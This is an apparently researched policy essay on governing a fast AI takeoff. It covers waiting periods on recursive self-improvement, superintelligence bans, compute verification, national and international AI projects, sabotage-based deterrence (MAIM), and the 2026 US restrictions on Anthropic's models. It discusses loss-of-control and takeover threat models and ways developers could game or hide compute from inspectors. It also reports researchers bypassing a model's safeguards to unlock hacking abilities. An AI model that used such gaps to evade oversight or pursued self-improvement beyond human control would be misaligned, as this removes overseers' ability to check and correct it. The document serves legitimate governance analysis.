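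The speed limit would make every frontier developer wait before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic now waits 14. The Straits Times reports that he thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to, and that a wait would stop the process from "accelerating out of control".

If Congress sets the waiting period by law, the companies also avoid the legal difficulty of agreeing with one another to hold back. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

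Congress can also impose penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's evaluators and the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks heed their supervisors because the government can punish them if they don't, and METR has no such backing. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by requiring evaluators by law. How much this helps will depend on the penalties. A fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter a company that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a law might need to let regulators shut down a training run.

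A law that the leading company helps to design could also protect that company from competition, because small developers find audits and risk assessments harder to afford and a general slowdown might preserve the current ranking. But a limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders first. If the leaders were allowed to double capability only every 7.2 months, while a competitor six months behind still doubled it every 3.6 months, the competitor would catch up in a year. According to Lotz, Amodei has also said that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection from strict rules would be more likely to ask for a weak federal law that overrode the states.

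### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law.

Reason magazine's November article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objects that the ban is too broad. If the list of precursor traits covers systems that people already use, the ban would apply to much more than superintelligence. However, a ban on superintelligence alone would take effect only once a developer already had it, which would be too late. In a takeoff of a few months, the last legal model and the first illegal one might be only weeks apart, so a ban has to start well below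 the level it is meant to prevent.

Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. This would target the process that could make takeoff fast, but it would need a limit on how much AI can contribute to AI research. In August, AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Banning any use of AI in AI research would disrupt every leading developer, but banning only complete automation might still allow almost all of the acceleration.

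A pause also has to end. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. If developers kept buying chips during a one-year pause, they would build up a compute overhang. At the recent rate of growth in training runs, the first run after the pause could be about 4.5 times as large as the last one before. Regulators could prevent this jump by letting the maximum size of training runs grow about 1.5-fold each quarter, so that 4.5-fold growth would take a year, as it did before the pause. Regulators would also have to limit how many of the new chips a developer could use for AI research, or the overhang would speed up research in other ways.

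A slowdown could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, slowing AI by a year could lead to many deaths. He still supports a slowdown because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

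People could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capability stays at its present level, because most of the economy has barely begun to use AI. A delay would therefore do less harm, except to patients who need a cure that only a stronger model could find. Leicht gives supporters of rapid progress another reason to accept moderate limits. If AI advances faster than institutions can adapt, frightened politicians might take control of the whole industry, which would delay the benefits much longer.

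### Britain's proposed G20 compact

No American law would bind Chinese developers. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and hopes to get members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

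The British government has announced no speed limit or penalty. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a problem for the standards, because a country could agree to the guardrail on control without anyone knowing how to check whether it had kept AI under control.

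So many governments may be able to agree quickly only on vague principles, and officials can add detail later. But waiting for a deal can delay laws at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither an agreement nor an AI law when a takeoff begins.

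Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the American lead of three to nine months would disappear in six to eighteen months. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown without China, but a weaker one against a short slowdown. Chinese developers also learn from American models and have about a seventh of America's computing power, so they might slow somewhat if the Americans did.

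Amodei wants the US to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping export controls on chips. The two policies could work together, since the controls protect the lead that a slowdown would use up, but China may not want to accept limits from a country trying to hold it back. So far the two countries have agreed on an incident reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help them manage an accident, but it wouldn't show either side whether the other had slowed down.

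The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Verifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional offer | A verified slowdown by other frontier developers | A slower pace or temporary pause, with no amount given | Systems that nobody has built yet | None stated, though others could resume |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | None | Tools that governments would help develop | None |
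| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Passage of the law | No superintelligence or precursor systems, and a pause in advanced development | Presumably the new department | Legal sanctions |
| Amodei's five principles | The start of training or internal deployment, and the completion of a frontier model | Waiting periods before new models can help build their successors | Embedded evaluators and auditors | For Congress to set |
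| OpenAI's evolving limits | A capability threshold without a number | How far superintelligence may exceed people | None named | None named |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | General safety standards but no speed limit | Independent experts | None announced |

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, their sales leave records, and large data centres are visible from space. The counts can still be far off, as the wide range in Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia shows. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are easy to miss. Even with an exact count, an inspector would know only what a developer could do with its chips.

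Inspectors could learn more from the work that a data centre does. During pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data continuously for weeks, while serving customers involves many smaller, separate jobs. Measuring network traffic could help tell these apart without revealing the model. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers. The work of AI systems doing research looks even more like ordinary customer use. Leicht notes that limits on resources such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks developers could game them fairly easily.

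A law could also make developers register each large training run in advance, with its start date, size and expected length. Inspectors could compare the register with electricity use and records from the chips. To check how a developer uses AI in its research, inspectors would need its model logs and access to its staff.

These checks become less useful if progress comes from software alone, because capability could then rise while the number of chips stayed the same. A fixed cap on the computing power used in a training run would also weaken over time. At the current rate of software progress, a run at the cap a year from now would achieve as much as a run three times the size would today. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep it equally strict, or by half every month if efficiency doubled monthly.

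Workload inspections would still help, because AI researchers run on chips, but inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a developer's chips. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a hidden 1 percent of that capacity could run 200,000 of them. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the hidden chips could run 20,000, probably more than OpenAI's human research staff.

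Records of research use would remain the most informative because they show whether AI is doing the work that drives the takeoff. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could tell whether development was safe if AI systems were rapidly building their successors. The evaluators could probably still enforce a waiting period, because they would only need to know whether anyone had used the new model for forbidden research, not how the model worked.

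Rival countries would find these inspections the hardest to accept, because an inspector who can read a laboratory's research logs can also steal its discoveries. The United States and China could more easily agree to count each other's chips, but they would learn little about progress in software that way. Such an agreement might therefore work fairly well while progress depends on bigger data centres, but fail once progress comes mainly from AI research.

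### How much warning each proposal needs

Anthropic's offer, OpenAI's limits and the Manchester Compact all depend on many months of warning. Governments or companies would have to negotiate the terms, build the checks and then decide whether a model had met the standard. That last step alone can take months, as METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown. Leicht worries that passing a bill may take longer than developing a new generation of models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

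A waiting period would also take months to become law, but after that it could work immediately. The wait would begin when a developer finished training a frontier model, and nobody would have to prove the model was dangerous. A ban could work as quickly if the forbidden traits were easy to recognise. If they weren't, the developer and the government could spend months in court arguing over whether a system counted as a precursor.

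Governments can also act within weeks without a new law, as the US government did when it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials decided on the restrictions with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions applied to access to the models, but a fast takeoff could continue inside a laboratory whose products were offline.

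Leicht expects that if politicians become alarmed before anyone has a better plan, they will close a laboratory or two, ban new releases, or outlaw recursive self-improvement. He wants governments to prepare limits on resources and the speed of progress, along with safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. A government might be able to order a waiting period within days, but it would need much longer to find inspectors, get them into the laboratories and teach them to read the logs. It can do that work now, before anyone agrees on when to slow down.

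## One central project, or rival states that deter each other

A government that doubts it can regulate several private laboratories could instead take over their work and merge them into one national project, or pool them with other countries' laboratories in an international one. It could also leave its developers alone and threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival state that seemed about to reach superintelligence first. All three plans assume that superintelligence could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and that companies shouldn't decide who gets it.

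### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner described the best-known national version in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge one way or another when AGI was close. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies would form. He thought private companies could not resist all-out Chinese espionage on their own. He also wanted a sane chain of command, without "random CEOs" in control of the country's most important defence project.

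In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Ackerman (2026) also argues for public control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to "oligarchs", so his main worry is the companies' owners, not China.

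Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The Manhattan Project analogy is misleading at least about funding. The US government had to pay for the bomb because no company was building one to sell. AI companies, according to Chan and colleagues, already invest a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, so a national AI project would mostly add secrecy, pooled chips and a single commander.

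Even secrecy would be hard to achieve. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing parts could bring Chinese "trojan horses" into the project's data centres, and that moving the supply chains to America would take years. The government could build trusted factories first in a gradual takeoff, but if takeoff were a year away, it would have to start with parts it didn't trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also points out that a large fraction of the top researchers are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting of staff would deprive the project of much of its talent.

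### An international project

The usual model for an international project is CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. Governments would contribute money, chips and researchers to a common laboratory, and a council of members would decide what it built. If private companies could still do frontier work, the laboratory would be one more competitor. Some proposals give the laboratory exclusive rights to that work, so members would have to stop their own companies from doing it. A superintelligence laboratory could hardly publish its results as CERN does, and any member with access to the model weights could leak them.

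An older precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Rivals could easily reject a similar offer from a country that leads in AI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if the first project to build AGI might become a world government. It favours a project led by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting power for each member and an explicit time limit, after which countries would agree on permanent arrangements. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible reassurance that the project wouldn't violate their sovereignty later. Both the reassurance and the time limit are hard to make credible, because nobody could enforce them against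 a project with a decisive strategic advantage. They would be more credible in a gradual takeoff, when outsiders might still have some bargaining power as the limit approached.

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join or, less drastically, that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment and minimum levels of security. Developers below the threshold would not need a licence. Companies could adopt some of these requirements voluntarily, and individual countries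 could then make them mandatory.

An inspectorate concentrates power much less than a joint project does, but it takes time to build. The IAEA dates from 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. OpenAI thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years, so its plan fits a gradual takeoff with a long warning. Three and a half years after OpenAI proposed it, no such agency exists. OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime". An agency that had to find every large project would also need a good deal of surveillance, though it could ignore small projects.

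| Proposal | Who joins | Private laboratories | Security | Who commands the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | The United States, with a coalition of democracies | Merge under government leadership | National defence secrecy | The US government |
| CERN-like laboratory with exclusive rights | Any willing states | Stay below the frontier | Shared, so one careless member can undo it | A council of member states |
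| Forethought's interim coalition | Democracies | Give way to a government-led project | For members to agree | Members with fixed voting power, for a limited time |
| OpenAI's inspectorate | Ideally every country with a large AI project | Continue under inspection | Minimum levels that the agency sets | Each developer, within the agency's limits |

### One Western project or several

Merging the American AI labs would end the race between them, in which a company that stops alone soon falls behind. A single project would only have to stay ahead of China, and it could use some of the American lead to work on safety. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, weigh this benefit against the drawbacks.

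A merger could speed America up and widen its lead, but bureaucracy could slow America down, and China could speed up in response. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. America starts six months ahead, and all figures are in months of progress at today's pace.

| What happens over one year | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stay separate | 12 | 12 | 6 |
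| A merger makes America 50% faster | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, and China also becomes 50% faster | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Bureaucracy makes America 25% slower | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| America loses four months to reorganisation and is then 50% faster, while China is 50% faster all year | 12 | 18 | 0 |

If both countries speed up equally, America stays just as far ahead in progress, but China needs only four months to cover what would have taken it six. Hadshar and Davidson point out that China could also try to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They add that a government that had merged its laboratories to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead than today's companies have.

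The argument for centralising may encourage China to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's story of national survival, presented as a forecast, makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This seems a fair criticism of "The Project", because a Chinese official who read about it would have good reason to recommend a Chinese version. The objection doesn't show that China would otherwise stay out of the race.

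A single project's effect on security is less clear than Aschenbrenner suggests. If spies have an independent 20 percent chance each year of stealing the best model from each of three companies, they have a 49 percent chance of stealing at least one in a given year. A single project would be safer if it kept its risk below 49 percent, which shouldn't be hard with government help. But it would be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks. Governments could instead help several companies protect themselves.

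The greatest drawback of a single project is concentrated power. Today, a company that abuses its position can lose customers and staff to a rival, and the government can restrain it. With one project, there would be no Western rival, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the government would be much closer to the project it was supposed to restrain. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects could relieve much of this concern, and says that designing an institution to govern a dominant project may be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

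How much it matters that a central project concentrates power depends on the takeoff. If a fast takeoff is going to produce one winner anyway, it may be better for an elected government with courts and a legislature to hold that power than for a company to. In a gradual takeoff with several developers close together, a central project would create a concentration of power that might otherwise never have arisen. The case for centralising is therefore strongest under a fast takeoff, which is also when a government would have the least time to set up a project and design checks on it.

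Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether one project would be better, and tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They recommend improving whichever arrangement comes about. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does this by proposing seven features for a project under direct US government control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control outright, noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for it. That history is a reason to be suspicious of these calls, but it includes nuclear weapons, which few people would leave to the market.

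### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google CEO Schmidt and Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper argues against a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence because it would provoke an attack. Satellites could easily spot a desert compound full of chips, and China would have reason to act before the project succeeded. America could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate China, and one it lost control of could threaten everyone. America would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

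Hendrycks and colleagues expect each side to hold back because it knows the other would disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first. The threats form an escalation ladder:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often |
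| Open cyberattack | Disrupting a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage could be hard to recognise because training runs are unpredictable anyway, and engineers might blame an ordinary bug. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.

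They think this standoff already exists, and they want to make it safer. States would make clear which actions would provoke which attacks, and they would build large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify them, much as America and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help states distinguish data centres used to seek dominance from ordinary ones that serve customers. The aim is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

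This would change what a developer should do with a lead. Hiding its best model to get further ahead would be wiser in an ordinary race, but here it could look like a bid for dominance, so it would be safer for the developer to let rivals see what it was doing.

### Seeing a bid for dominance, stopping it and being believed

A state can't deter a project it doesn't notice. If takeoff depends on ever larger data centres, satellite images would give rivals years of warning. If it comes from better software, it could happen in existing data centres, after a developer moves its chips from serving customers to research. A rival would then need to spy on the company from inside. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program, would be enough at most companies. But developers are now trying hard to close such gaps, and better security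 against theft also makes a secret bid for dominance harder to detect.

Recent events suggest that a strategic advance can stay hidden from the public for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies began telling the US government in the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that this stayed secret until the end of the year. Chinese intelligence may have known. Suppose a state needs three months to discover a project, confirm what it is and decide to act. That delay matters less at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, the project would become eight times as capable during those three months.

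A gradual takeoff poses a different problem because no single step looks worth a fight. Suppose a state would attack only to prevent at least a 10 percent chance of being dominated. If its rival takes twenty steps that each add a 1 percent chance, no step justifies an attack, but the combined chance is about 18 percent. States could agree on a limit in advance, and inspections might show when one of them was near it, but they would still need a measure of dangerous AI research that both sides accepted.

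Damaging a project is easier than keeping it from succeeding. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Their argument is convincing for the buildings, but the developer could keep copies of its models elsewhere, and its staff would remember what they had learned. If covert sabotage delayed a project by six weeks twice a year, the project would lose about a quarter of its time, and it would improve its defences after each attack. That delay might be enough in a gradual takeoff, where a rival could use the time to catch up.

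In a fast takeoff, a rival state could quickly lose its chance to attack an AI project. A developer whose software became 100 times as efficient could repeat its earlier work with a hundredth of the chips, at a site nobody was monitoring. Its AI might also be better at defending computers than the rival's was at breaking into them. The rival would therefore have to attack early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

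Finally, the rival has to believe the threat. A nuclear power can test a missile in public, but a state that demonstrates a way into another country's data centres gives that country a chance to block it. Missile strikes don't have this problem, but threatening to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a training run may sound like a bluff. The threat is more believable in a fast takeoff, because the attacker would have more to lose by waiting, but leaders would also have the least time to check whether an alarm was false.

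Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war particularly plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They still think that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider clarifying whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated AI research, and to practise with war games. Both are easier to do before a crisis, since a threat can't influence a rival's decision to start if the rival first hears of it during a takeoff.

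MAIM probably works best as a reason to accept inspections, because a state that fears sabotage can gain by showing that it isn't trying to dominate. It is much less reliable as the only protection against a takeoff that lasts a few months.

### What the US government did in 2026

Deterrence also requires that a government can stop its own developers, because private companies run the American projects that China would threaten. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off public access to a model within hours.

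Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

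The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, the government hadn't published the order.

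Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic couldn't fix the problem, because a model that can repair insecure code can also find its flaws. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

The order went further than a product recall because Anthropic's foreign researchers also lost access to the models, though its American researchers could still use them. The order made no exception for allies, which would be a poor start for a coalition of democracies.

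Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every developer except a favourite. Officials restricted both leading companies, which is some evidence against favouritism, but nobody can rule it out without published criteria. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wants a law setting out a fair and transparent process. In the meantime, it has promised officials earlier access to its most capable models.

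Control has since moved towards the intelligence agencies. In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares all this to a secret regulatory regime. But the government doesn't run the laboratories. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's testers had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came from Anthropic's early-access programme.

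The most far-reaching intervention concerns the companies' unreleased research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on cryptography and leave further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but attributes it to the administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. One reason for the request was a fear that China would steal the results. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

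If the reports are right, the government has tried to stop a line of research inside the laboratories, where a fast takeoff would begin, as well as the sale of a finished model. It could do this informally because it was asking only a few American companies to give up one subject. If it asked them to stop automating AI research, they would have to give up far more, so they would have a stronger reason to refuse or to carry on in secret.

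## Spreading access and power, and how gradual change can still go wrong

A developer or government that fears a single winner can also try to prevent one by giving many people strong AI. OpenAI began with this strategy. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the original press release, which promised distribution only as broad "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day, but the website's current version omits "safely".

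### The argument about openness

Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI with Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether open research would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and can contain the bad ones together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if there were only one enormously powerful AI, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

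Scott Alexander replied within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He agreed that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it. There would then be many roughly equal AIs, and the main worry would be who owned them. But he thought AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. People would then have almost no time to use their own AIs for defence before events were out of anyone's control.

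Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. If Dr. Good publishes his methods while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately, so the least careful person determines how soon the AI is used. The danger grows quickly as more groups get the methods. If each group has an independent 5 percent chance of skipping the tests, the chance that at least one skips them is 23 percent with five groups and over 99 percent with a hundred.

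He also doubted that openness was necessary in a gradual takeoff, because a government would notice a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself and would break it up or regulate it. A company could overpower the government only by growing too fast for officials to react, and in that case publishing its research would be most dangerous. This is a good argument, but it assumes that governments can see how strong a company is. Kokotajlo's company that "goes quiet" could build a decisive lead over several years while its products looked ordinary.

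About two weeks later, after someone had sent Musk the essay, Ilya Sutskever largely conceded the point in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman. If takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He proposed that OpenAI become less open as AI got closer (quoted in Willison, 2024), with "open" meaning that everyone benefits from AI even if OpenAI doesn't share the science. He still wanted to share everything in the short term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange after Musk sued the company.

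Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. His point has held up well, since nobody can train a frontier model at home from published methods. But it doesn't answer Sutskever's concern about an unscrupulous actor who already has the hardware, which could be a state or a large company. It is also less reassuring when a developer publishes a trained model's weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

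### Four meanings of distribution

Developers who promise to distribute AI or its power may mean any of four arrangements, which would affect the leading developer very differently.

| Arrangement | What other people get | What the leading developer can keep | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap access | Use of a model on the company's servers | The weights, the chips and any better private model | The company or a government switches it off |
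| Open weights | A model they can run and change themselves | The chips and any newer model | They lack chips, or the model becomes outdated |
| Several competing developers | A choice of suppliers | Its lead, as long as rivals don't catch up | The rivals merge, fail or fall behind |
| Public say over decisions | Laws, votes or seats on the bodies that decide | Whatever the rules allow | The government repeals or ignores the rules |

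Cheap access to AI can do a lot of good. OpenAI said in 2024 that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its product, and it now wants everyone to have a personal AGI. But customers gain no control over the company, and they can lose access at short notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

Cheap access does little to restrain a developer that keeps its best model and most of the computing power, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose its private model gets four times as much research done per chip as the best public model.

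| Situation | Share of all AI research work |
|---|---|
| One developer has half of all chips and the private model, and everyone else uses the public one | 80% for the leader |
| The leader gives everyone its best model but keeps its chips | 50% for the leader |
| Three developers each have a quarter of the chips and an equally good private model, and everyone else uses the public one | 31% for each of the three |

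Making the public model free changes none of these figures. Publishing the weights of the best model reduces the leader's share, but open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by a few months, so the leader would normally keep most of its advantage. Open weights do guarantee a minimum level of access, because nobody can take back a downloaded model and independent researchers can study it without asking permission. But this also means that nobody can take the model back from someone who removes its safeguards.

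Competing developers are a stronger check, because they have both chips and private models. Musk gave this reason for launching xAI, saying he didn't want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Competition doesn't require openness either. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* described growing secrecy about how companies build their models, even as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other. But competition also creates a race. Musk has now helped found two AI developers to prevent any one company from dominating, and each has given the others another reason to hurry.

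A regulator, unlike a rival, could require a developer to disclose its private models, share them with other institutions or limit how many chips it uses for AI research. But the regulator needs inspectors who understand what the company shows them and penalties strong enough to deter it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also oversees practices across the whole company, according to the OpenAI Foundation, but its members are the Foundation's own directors, so it provides a check on management without giving the public a say.

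Dean Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes for himself in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He rejects both concentration, which could let one or a few companies control the economy, and complete decentralisation, which could let any malicious individual harm millions. He takes his model from the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against each other so that none could dominate. He thinks that only a small class of risks should need collective action, and that when an AI system does something that could injure bystanders, investigators should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation.

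This approach combines competing developers with some public authority, and is more realistic than hoping that cheap access will spread power by itself. But the balance would be hard to keep during a fast takeoff. If one of several equally capable developers began to double its capability every month while its rivals still took 3.6 months, it would be 20 times as capable as them after half a year. The American founders expected their institutions to have much longer to respond.

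### Strengthening defences first

Altman's answer to the question about Dr. Evil depended on defenders winning. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to make that more likely in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of new diseases.

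Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should make society more resilient and be wary of restricting strong AI to a few trusted groups. Restriction fails if one model leaks, and until then it leaves fewer people able to work on defences. By contrast, an email provider that blocks fraudulent messages protects its users no matter who wrote the messages or which model they used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly, so their plan assumes there is plenty of time to carry it out.

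Altman and Pachocki also want resilience, which they compare to the seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars safe enough for general use. The US government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T, which makes the comparison less encouraging.

A developer can give a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Their head start ends when the developer releases the model widely or another developer matches it. If the head start is four months and repairs take ten months, people are exposed for six months. If faster progress cuts the head start to two weeks, they are exposed for nine and a half months, unless AI also speeds up the repairs.

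AI can write a software patch quickly, but people still have to install it. The WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited. A published fix can even help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Factories and hospitals may use equipment for years after its maker stops updating it.

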